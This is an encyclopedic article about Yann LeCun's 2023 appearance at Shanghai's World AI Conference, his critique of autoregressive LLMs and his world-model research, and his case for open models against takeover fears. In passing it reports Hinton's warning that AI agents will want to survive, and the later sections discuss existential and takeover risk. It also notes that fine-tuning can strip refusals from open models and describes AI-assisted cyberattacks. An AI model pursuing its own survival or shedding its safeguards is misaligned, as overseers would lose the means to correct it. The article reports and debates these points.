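# Yann LeCun at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference

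## The conference and the record of LeCun's appearances

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly meeting and trade exhibition that Chinese government bodies have hosted in Shanghai since 2018. LeCun's only confirmed appearance there was on 6 July 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He joined the opening ceremony by video link for a conversation about the ethics and governance of AI. No recording or transcript has surfaced, and the only record of what he said is a few lines of press paraphrase, but he explained his views at length in talks he gave elsewhere in the same months.

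### The conference

Shanghai's city government runs WAIC jointly with national bodies. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named that year's co-sponsors as the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries for industry and for science, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the China Association for Science and Technology. The organisers described a programme of opening and closing ceremonies, two plenary sessions, ten themed forums and an unspecified number of "ecosystem" forums. The accompanying exhibition covered 50,000 square metres and had more than 400 exhibitors.

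Zhang (2023), in *LLMs to Bestride World AI Conference in Shanghai*, reports that the conference's first five editions drew more than 600,000 visitors in person and 1.5 billion online, though the online figure presumably counts views. At those editions, companies and officials also signed more than 200 industrial projects worth 70 billion yuan (9.6 billion US dollars).

The opening ceremony is the political part of the conference. In 2023 the city expected over 1,400 guests, and press reports of the opening name about fifteen speakers. Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, spoke, and the mayor attended. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), a Shanghai Daily article, described their presence as a sign of the city's commitment to AI, one of its three strategic industries. More senior officials have attended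 since. Li Qiang was Shanghai's Party secretary at the first edition, where Jack Ma of Alibaba began his speech by greeting him, according to a transcript in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. Li returned in 2025 as China's premier, gave the keynote and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported that day. On the eve of the 2026 edition, which Xi Jinping attended, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the organization.

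A slot in that ceremony therefore shows that the organisers thought a guest both eminent and acceptable to senior officials, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed with him. Elon Musk used his slot in 2023 to warn that AI might turn out badly, and in 2025 the organisers gave a keynote to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and disagrees with him about the danger of AI.

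### LeCun

LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987, worked briefly in Toronto and joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. His best-known contribution is the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images. It applies the same small grid of learned weights to every part of a picture, so it can detect a learned feature anywhere in the picture and needs far fewer weights than a network with a separate connection for each pixel. He became a professor at New York University in 2003 and joined Facebook in 2013 as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR. He was the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Dartmouth's short biography *Yann LeCun*.

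LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award. The citation, which AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) repeated when it hosted all three, credits them with the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a critical component of computing. The three also received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025, as James Manyika notes when introducing his published conversation with LeCun in *Learning Abstractions* (Manyika and LeCun, 2026). Chinese reports often call them the "big three" of deep learning. These reports usually give LeCun his Chinese name, 杨立昆 (Yang Likun), so finding him in conference programmes requires searching under both names.

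LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris that December. He is executive chairman of the company, which raised 1.03 billion dollars in its first funding round. It aims to build world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, in particular after a given action. LeCun said at the RAISE summit in July 2026 that he had left Meta to pursue world models and considers large language models a dead end, Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He made much the same case in Seoul on 12 October 2026, and it reached Chinese readers within hours through *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a summary of a Korea Herald article by the technology site IT之家.

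A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It usually writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download those numbers. Open source in the strict sense also requires openness about code and data, but speakers often use the term for open-weight models too. Part of the dispute over openness concerns existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have copied. LeCun discusses openness and this risk together in many of his talks, but reports from Shanghai include only his views on openness.

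### The dialogue of 6 July 2023

The 2023 edition ran from 6 to 8 July, a little over seven months after the release of ChatGPT. LLMs dominated it, with more than thirty on show. The opening ceremony took place at the Shanghai World Expo Center on the first morning.

Musk, speaking by video, said the ratio of machine computing power to human brainpower was rising steeply every year, which made the present a critical time for civilisation. He expected robots to outnumber people one day and full self-driving to arrive before the end of 2023. Jiemian's *WAIC 2023* (2023) quoted his warning of "some chance of a negative future", which he wanted everyone to work to prevent.

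LeCun's part was a dialogue with Yu Kai, the founder and chief executive of Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes chips for driver assistance. The fullest account in the Chinese press is one sentence in 环球网's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), an article on the Global Times newspaper's website. It reports that LeCun described innovative ways to meet the ethical and governance demands of future AI, and said that open source is the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and practical. China Daily's English-language article *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023) reports the same dialogue and topic but gives a softer version of the claim.

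Both outlets describe a conversation, and neither mentions a separate keynote. In a conversation, the other speaker's questions influence which subjects come up, and the one-line paraphrase does not show whether LeCun raised open source himself, what he contrasted it with, or how Yu replied. He probably spoke English, in which case the word "only" also went through a translator and a reporter. The report is still believable, because he made the same claim in similar terms to another audience that year.

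LeCun took part remotely. According to a picture story by Yicai Global (2023), the English service of a Shanghai business news group, he and Yu talked "via video link" about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) and future standards. No other source specifies the format, and none contradicts this account. It is unclear from the caption whether Yu was on the stage or also on a screen.

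The rest of the ceremony gives some idea of the company he was in:

- Andrew Yao (姚期智), who won the Turing Award in 2000 and heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, led a discussion of where AI theory would go next. His own answer was robots that can see, hear and learn new skills in any surroundings.
- Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the AI company SenseTime, presented his research group's work, including a three-dimensional model of an entire city.
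- Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, talked with Saifur Rahman, president of the engineers' association IEEE, about international cooperation in technology.
- Executives from Huawei, Microsoft and SenseTime spoke about their products and the industry, and a vice minister of industry gave figures for its size: 500 billion yuan and more than 4,300 core firms.
- Three younger researchers also appeared, among them Yang Zhilin, founder of the start-up Moonshot AI.

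The same ceremony included an awards presentation, several product launches and the founding of an alliance to pool training data, so LeCun and Yu probably had little time.

Yicai published a separate video page for the conversation between Shum and Rahman, *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* (2023). No such page for LeCun and Yu has been found in English or Chinese. Until one is, nobody can quote LeCun from WAIC or show that he discussed self-supervised learning or existential risk there.

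### Two other talks of 2023

A search for LeCun's "Shanghai speech" is likely to turn up his remote lecture to the BAAI Conference, the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He gave it on 9 June 2023, less than four weeks before WAIC opened. 品玩's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the lecture's title as "Towards machines that can learn, reason and plan" and summarises its technical argument.

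LeCun's Beijing lecture and Shanghai dialogue are easy to confuse because he addressed both large Chinese AI conferences by video in the same summer, and the Chinese press used the same Chinese name for him both times. The Beijing lecture was documented in detail and the Shanghai dialogue hardly at all, so writers looking for quotations from his WAIC appearance tend to use the Beijing text. The format distinguishes them, since the Beijing lecture was a long solo argument about prediction, reasoning and planning, while reports from Shanghai describe an exchange with Yu Kai on ethics, governance and open source.

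An event in Hong Kong is harder to distinguish from the Shanghai one by content. LeCun took part in the AI New Horizons 2023 symposium there, and the summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) includes the statement that open source "is the only option", next to his view that robots will not take over the world. This wording is very close to the sentence from Shanghai. The format was also similar. LeCun spoke in a fireside chat with two partners, one of them a Professor Shum, evidently the Harry Shum who had spoken at the WAIC opening. A quotation that combines open source with a denial of robot takeover therefore needs to be checked against the Hong Kong event before it is attributed to Shanghai.

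### The other editions

No programme, guest list or press report has been found that places LeCun at any other edition under either of his names. This does not establish that he was absent, since two accounts of the 2023 conference omit him even though he took part. At a briefing on 29 June 2023, the city announced that four Turing Award winners would attend, naming David Patterson, Joseph Sifakis, Manuel Blum and Yao but not LeCun. He was part of the opening ceremony a week later, but Shanghai Daily's article on the ceremony does not mention him.

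The evidence for the early years is thin. The 2018 edition met from 17 to 19 September on Shanghai's West Bund, and the Fujian compilation covers a selection of its speeches. *A Look Inside the 2019 World AI Conference's Main Forum* (Liao, 2019) records that the main scientific forum that year featured Raj Reddy, a Turing Award winner from Carnegie Mellon University, and the German researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, among others. Musk also came to Shanghai in 2019 to debate Jack Ma. These sources do not show who spoke in the dozens of smaller sessions.

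The evidence that LeCun was absent is strongest for 2020, when the pandemic moved most of the conference online and speakers could join as easily from New York as from Beijing. Dou (2020), in *Shanghai Expects World AI Conference to Debut Over 50 Major Achievements*, reported that the city expected seven Turing Award winners. Two days later, TechNode (2020) published a partial list of speakers that included six of them, Blum, Patterson, Sifakis, Yao, John Hopcroft and Judea Pearl. Bengio, who joined the opening by video according to China Daily (2020), was a seventh. If the city's count was right and did not change, LeCun was not among the seven, but such counts do change, as the 2023 briefing shows.

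The documented names for 2021 and 2022 all come from one part of the opening ceremony, Harry Shum's yearly fireside chat. In 2021 his guests were the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the consultant Joshua Cooper Ramo, and in 2022 his guest was the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau. The 2024 conference opened on 4 July, and 郑 (2024) reported at length on a talk at its scientific forum by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, about routes to artificial general intelligence. Neither source is a full speaker list.

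Hinton was the most prominent scientist at the 2025 conference. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quoted his argument that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. He also held a public dialogue with Zhou that day, 26 July, described in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). After Hinton's appearance, all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award had addressed the conference, in different years.

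LeCun's attendance would be least surprising at the 2026 edition, held from 17 to 20 July. Ten days before it opened, the city expected nine Turing and Nobel laureates. 第一财经's *9位图灵奖、诺贝尔奖得主将参加2026世界人工智能大会* (2026) named Bengio, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, the quantum cryptographer Gilles Brassard and the chemist Omar Yaghi. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *WAIC Highlights Part Two*, named the same four on the opening day. The organisers' overview, 世界人工智能大会's *WAIC 2026* (2026), adds Yao. If Yao is one of the nine, four remain unidentified, and LeCun could in principle be among them.

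That overview also advertises a round table on world models, the focus of LeCun's new company. LeCun was not among the six panelists, who were founders, executives and technical leads of Chinese firms, including Ant Group's robotics arm and the robot maker AgiBot.

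## The technical argument in his transcribed talks

LeCun had argued for world models to a Chinese audience three years earlier, in his Beijing lecture of 9 June 2023. 品玩 published an English transcript of the full lecture and the questions that followed, taken from the conference's live captions. The captions contain errors, such as "submax" for "softmax", but LeCun's slides for two later talks cover the same material and clarify most of the garbled passages.

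He described a direction for the next decade of research and some preliminary results, and stressed that nobody had a complete system. His starting point was that machines learn badly compared with people and animals. Supervised learning needs too many human-labeled examples, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) needs an enormous number of trials. Yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes.

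### Self-supervised learning

LeCun's hope for closing that gap is self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts hidden or later parts of its data from the rest. Nobody has to label anything, because the hidden parts serve as the labels. With text it works like this:

1. Take a passage and remove some of the words.
2. Feed what remains to a neural network, which predicts the missing words.
3. Compare the prediction with the words that were there, and adjust the network's parameters slightly so that the right words become more probable.
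4. Repeat this over a very large amount of text, then reuse the network. To fill the gaps well, it has had to form useful internal representations of text, and developers can build on these for translation or classification.

An LLM is a special case in which the hidden part is always the next token. Once trained, it adds each token it predicts to its input before predicting the next, which is called autoregressive generation. LeCun told the Beijing audience that the results were amazing and that such models were good writing and programming aids. He had not expected text to be where the method succeeded. In his conversation with Manyika, published in early 2026, he recalled working on video prediction for at least ten years before that success, hoping that a system that could predict video would come to understand the physical world. Video turned out to be much harder to predict than text.

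### The case against LLMs

One of LeCun's arguments is that an LLM uses as much computation on a trivial token as on one that decides a difficult proof, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. He concluded in Beijing that these systems react quickly and do not really reason or plan.

The weakness of this argument is that a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. In a chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each step adds computation. LeCun acknowledges this in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), an edited Chinese version of his keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) that September, where he presents chain of thought as a way to compensate for the lack of any reasoning within a single token. He regards it as a trick, according to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of another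 of his talks. Even so, it removes the fixed limit on how much an LLM can compute before it answers.

His best-known argument is that errors accumulate. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers in one small part of it. If each new token has a probability e of leaving that part, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. A better model only postpones the problem, since cutting e tenfold allows an answer about ten times as long with the same probability of being correct. LeCun blamed autoregressive generation itself and called for a redesign.

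He stated the independence assumption aloud in Beijing. It is missing from the slide in LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a Harvard lecture of 28 March 2024, but appears again in LeCun's *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), a New York University (NYU) seminar of 10 September 2025. Without this assumption, the probability of a correct answer need not fall exponentially with length. For example, a model might make no errors on nine questions out of ten and get each token wrong with probability 0.1 on the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.01 per token, but it would answer at least 90% of the questions correctly at any length. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because a model is more accurate on some subjects than others and a few tokens in an answer are much harder to get right than the rest. Even then, the decline is exponential if the chance of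 a mistake at each token, given that all earlier tokens are right, stays above some fixed level greater than zero however long the answer grows.

The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that detects a wrong step and redoes it can still reach the right result, so its accuracy depends on the rate of uncorrected errors. If e is 0.01 and the model corrects 99% of its errors, the effective rate is 0.0001, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time.

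An outside check can achieve as much. Suppose the same 1,000 tokens are split into ten blocks of 100, and the model gets each block right 37% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts at every block, and a reliable checker picks out a correct one when there is one, each block succeeds about 99% of the time and the whole answer about 90%. The model has to generate ten times as much text.

Reliable checkers exist only for some kinds of work. LeCun told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so a system can rate its own attempts, whereas most other answers need a human judge. He also described systems that generate many candidates and select the best, and said that these are no longer pure LLMs. The mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also emphasized checking in a conversation on 4 March 2026. According to OpenAI's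 summary (2026), they saw AI as helpful with neglected mathematical problems, especially when verification is strong. The formula fairly describes a model that errs at a constant rate and never checks its work, but it sets no limit on a model that checks its work.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little data, though his estimates have changed. At Harvard in 2024, he put an LLM's training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumed that the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry 10 bytes per second each, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the LLM. Eighteen months later, at NYU, he assumed 1 byte per second per fibre and a larger body of text, which made the two totals about equal, at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. He has used the equal totals since. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report of 30 November on a recent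 interview, includes this version along with his conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

That conclusion does not follow from the byte counts. Most of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier, so the raw total overstates how much a child could learn from it. Children born blind also develop normal intelligence without visual data. The comparison does show that video is a vast source of data about the physical world, and JEPA is LeCun's proposal for using it.

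### JEPA

Prediction works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do this for the next frame of a video, which consists of a huge number of continuously varying values. A network that must predict a single frame averages the possible futures, which produces a blurry image. LeCun showed examples in Beijing, including an overhead view of cars on a highway.

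The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture makes its predictions about something simpler than the frame. Let x be what the system has observed, y what comes next, and a an action taken in between. In the notation of the NYU slides, training goes as follows:

1. Encoders turn both observations into representations, sx = Enc(x) and sy = Enc(y). A representation is a list of numbers that need not preserve every detail.
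2. A predictor estimates the later representation from the earlier one and the action: py = Pred(sx, a).
3. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor to reduce the distance between py and sy.

The system never has to reproduce y, so the encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature without using the position and speed of every molecule. If several futures remain possible, the predictor receives an extra variable, z, and different values of z yield different predictions.

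The system can succeed trivially at the third step if its encoder outputs the same constant for every input, which makes prediction perfect but means the system has learned nothing. A JEPA can fail this way because it produces its own target, whereas the data fix the target of a network that predicts pixels. LeCun calls this failure collapse, and he told the Beijing audience that preventing it was the core of the talk.

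The method he presented, VICReg, adds two penalties to the prediction error. Both are calculated over a batch of examples:

- *Variance.* Each component of the representation incurs a penalty of max(0, 1 − σ), where σ is its standard deviation across the batch. A constant has σ = 0 and incurs the full penalty.
- *Covariance.* For every pair of different components, the penalty is the square of their covariance. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the variance term by copying one varying number into every component.

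An additional network expands the representation before these penalties apply, which makes the representation's components more independent. By contrast, training has to limit the information in the variable z, because otherwise the predictor could get the answer directly from z.

The theory is incomplete. To rule out collapse properly, researchers would need a lower bound on how much information a representation holds, and LeCun noted at NYU that they have only upper bounds. The results with images are good. In Beijing he reported about 81% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, for I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representation of a whole image from a partly masked copy. That was on a par with methods that use hand-designed distortions of the training images. This result is evidence that the training method learns useful features, but recognising images does not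 require planning.

### Planning with a world model

A JEPA that takes actions into account is a world model. In what LeCun calls objective-driven AI, the system chooses its actions by searching through that model's predictions. It encodes the present situation, then applies the predictor once for each action in a possible sequence to get a series of future states. A cost function scores those states. One term measures how far the last state is from the goal, and others act as fixed guardrails, which LeCun believes would make such systems safe.

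Next, the system revises the imagined actions to lower the total cost, and it acts only when it has found a good plan. LeCun wants every component to be differentiable so that the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and therefore which way to adjust the action. Training uses the same calculus to change a network's parameters, but here only the plan changes. The system can run more rounds of search on a hard problem than on an easy one, which addresses his complaint about fixed computation.

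Control engineers have long planned this way and call it model predictive control. LeCun wants the system to learn the model from observation and to plan at several levels at once. His example in Beijing was a trip there from New York. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means taking a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from a chair, and so on down to controlling muscles millisecond by millisecond. He said nobody had built such a system or proved it could work. By 2025 he could show planning at a single level. DINO-WM, which he developed with Gaoyue Zhou, Hengkai Pan and Lerrel Pinto, planned routes through a simple maze and ways to push a T-shaped block and rearrange a rope.

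Errors also compound in world models. Each time the predictor works from its own output, it adds some error, so a long plan may depend on a prediction that is far from reality. Planning at several levels helps, since a high level can cover a long period in a few steps. The system can also observe the world again after each action and replan. But this is correction from outside, and the formula doesn't apply to an LLM that is corrected that way either.

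### The argument in 2026

In the question session in Beijing, LeCun predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive LLMs within five years, a period that ends in June 2028. Three and a half years after the talk, the leading systems still generate text token by token, though developers now train them to reason at length and connect them to tools. LeCun has not softened his advice, and at ECCV in September 2026 he told computer-vision researchers to stop working on LLMs.

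However, LeCun has changed his account of what LLMs cannot do. At Harvard in March 2024, he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they were not good for. At NYU in September 2025, he counted theorem proving among AI's achievements and asked where his domestic robot was. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that predicting the next token works very well for code and mathematics, whose sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). At the same event, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

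Mathematics is a large exception. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge in which models solved more than half of ten research-level problems, chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Much bigger results followed. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a task. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that on 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology, also with a Lean proof of the main result.

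These proofs are strong evidence against the argument of 2023. A single wrong step invalidates a proof, so if errors compounded as the formula predicts, models could not produce long proofs. The proofs also meet LeCun's own standard for intelligence, which he defined at ECCV as the ability to solve new problems without having trained on them. No training data contain the proof of an open conjecture. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind had already made this point in a debate with LeCun, using the smaller example of Olympiad problems absent from the training data. The Decoder reported that Brown saw no sign of progress levelling off.

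AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun objected that almost no agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. He argued that this is a very bad way of choosing actions, and possibly a dangerous one, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A coding agent can largely get around the problem by running the program, reading the error message and trying again, which works well as long as mistakes are easy to undo. A robot carrying dishes or an agent controlling a chemical plant can't do this, so the objection is much stronger there.

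The evidence on robots is mixed. LeCun said at the RAISE summit in Paris in July 2026 that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Four months later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is far from useless, but it falls far short of the standard LeCun set in Seoul, where he compared robots with a ten-year-old who can do household chores without training, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. A simulator is also usually more orderly than a real kitchen. Since current models learn from images as well as text,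 even a perfect score would not refute his claim about text alone.

The two approaches may end up in the same machine. In Seoul on 14 October 2026, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, proposed that factory robots combine a world model, which predicts the results of actions, with a faster model that turns images and instructions directly into movement. The faster models usually start from a pretrained language model. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that Garrido cited a study with a 70% success rate on robot tasks. That figure is not comparable with the 61%, which came from a different test. LeCun does not expect quick results from his own approach. At Brown he said only that within five years researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

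## His case for open models and against fear of AI takeover

The press reports from WAIC 2023 give LeCun's conclusion that open source is the only way to safe and beneficial AI platforms, but not his reasons. He gave those in Hong Kong and on X later that year, on a podcast in 2024 and at a summit in Geneva in 2025. His argument that AI will not take over is independent of his argument for open source, but the two conflict in one respect. LeCun expects developers to make AI safe by correcting faults as they appear, and they cannot correct copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

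### The argument for open models

His case rests on four premises:

1. *AI assistants will stand between people and most information.* At the Hong Kong symposium, LeCun predicted that assistants would mediate all interactions with the digital world and become "a repository of all human knowledge and culture", as HKUST reported. He expected AI to become shared infrastructure, like the internet.
2. *No assistant is neutral.* On 8 July 2025 he spoke by video to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that people need a choice of assistants with different languages, values and political biases, for the same reason that they need a diverse press.
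3. *A few proprietary providers would have too much power.* In October 2023 he warned on X that if governments regulated open-source AI, a handful of American and Chinese companies would control the platforms. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* quotes him as saying that this keeps him up at night. In March 2024 he called it a bigger danger than everything else, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.
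4. *Outsiders can inspect an open system and adapt it.* In Geneva he said that open software runs the internet because more people look for its bugs and fix them sooner.

Some of LeCun's opponents share his worry about concentrated power. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, concedes that limiting the open release of very powerful systems could threaten democracy by leaving a few laboratories in control. He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded but independent of any one government. This network would not give every culture its own assistant, but it shows that LeCun's premises do not establish openness as the only possible remedy.

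LeCun also forecasts less diversity than the second premise might suggest. In Geneva he said he expected one or two open platforms to dominate, as Linux does among operating systems, with two or three proprietary ones in niche markets. Variety would then come from what people build on top, but whoever trains the shared model would still choose its data. LeCun proposes sharing the training too. Nam reports that he is now chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to build a large model this way. Each region would train the common model on its own data and pass on only the resulting parameters, which the project would combine into a new common model. Countries could keep their data, but they would still have to agree on how much each region's contribution counts.

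Thompson asked for empirical evidence that openness makes AI safer. LeCun pointed to the record of open software and to the many academic safety studies that depend on open models, because researchers need to run and modify a model themselves. The second point is solid, but the software comparison only partly applies. A programmer can find the faulty line in source code and publish a patch, while nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Correcting a model usually takes more training, and people who have the old version don't have to replace it.

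Meta had a commercial reason to agree with LeCun. Harry Shum said in Hong Kong that the leading company in a market would not want to open its models, while the second has to consider it. The Decoder suggests that Meta could profit if its models became a standard like Google's Android, but it thinks LeCun believes what he says. His work for Tapestry after leaving Meta supports that view.

In Geneva, Thompson also raised DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had drawn on Meta's open Llama models. LeCun replied that restrictions would only delay rivals while slowing the West down, and that Meta's researchers had learned tricks from Chinese models in turn. He added that 12 of the 13 people who built the first Llama worked in Paris. His reply is good about ideas, which spread through papers and people anyway, but weaker about parameters, because a rival who knows the method still has to pay for training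 unless the parameters are openly released.

### The bomb comparison

That saving also gives force to Hinton's comparison between releasing large models and releasing the atomic bomb. LeCun rejected the comparison in an interview for AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*. The article is undated, but it quotes a post he made on X that day, which places it in May 2024. He said that AI "is not a bomb; it is not meant to kill people", that its purpose is to make people smarter, and that it is not that dangerous. He also said he would still favour open release once AI was powerful enough to affect humanity.

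The appeal to purpose does not help him much, because what matters is access. People have made bombs from fertiliser, which is meant for crops. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, and the main obstacle for most groups is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. With a large model, the obstacle is the training run, which can cost many millions of dollars, and a developer that releases the parameters gives away the result. Anyone can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) for a tiny fraction of that sum. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and users can use it to remove those refusals. If a serious danger emerges later, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one.

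In other ways the comparison goes too far. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has no everyday use and cannot protect a city from another one, an open model has many uses, including finding and repairing the flaws that attackers exploit. Someone who wants to do harm with a model also needs a target and often materials or access, so others still have chances to intervene. Hinton is right that release is irreversible, but the harm depends on what the particular model can do. Neither his comparison nor LeCun's unconditional yes accounts for the differences between models.

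In April 2023 LeCun and his ally Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, discussed a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng says that even the most powerful governments cannot shut off a pathogen after its release, but they can make companies shut down their servers if AI causes harm. He calls this "another strong defense". It does not cover open-weight models, which, like a pathogen, cannot be shut off after release.

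Bengio has since called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Arms control works partly by tracking scarce material, but copies of a model are not scarce, so a comparable control would have to apply before release.

### Attacks with open models in 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Developers had originally written these programs for security teams testing their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these programs,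 "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to companies' closed models.

Much of the agency's account favours LeCun. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capabilities beyond a typical attacker's. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) also reports the agency's judgement that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A ban on open models would not have stopped every attacker, since attackers could also use resold access to models. But a company that notices misuse can close the account, which is not possible with a downloaded model.

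"Preventable" also means that a well-run organisation could stop the attack, and cheaper attacks reach more badly run organisations. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, similarly said that the danger came from long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit "at a scale that was once unimaginable", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

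A week after its November post, the agency issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, which had no planted flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice that followed, which was to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Open models have generally followed the best closed ones after a delay, so November's reassuring findings about that autumn's open models may not hold for those of 2027.

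LeCun is more hopeful about the long run. In Seoul on 12 October he said that AI might come to favour defenders, who usually have more resources and can share information more openly, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. That is plausible for a large bank but less so for a small hospital. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, though it says they can still do much with it. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's server, but a defender's agent that does so causes the damage it was supposed to prevent.

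### Why LeCun does not expect a takeover

LeCun's argument against existential risk begins with the claim that a system must want to dominate in order to do so. He says that humans and some other animals have that drive because they are social species, that solitary species lack it, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine, however intelligent. He made this argument with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in a 2019 Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", and repeated it to Ng in April 2023.

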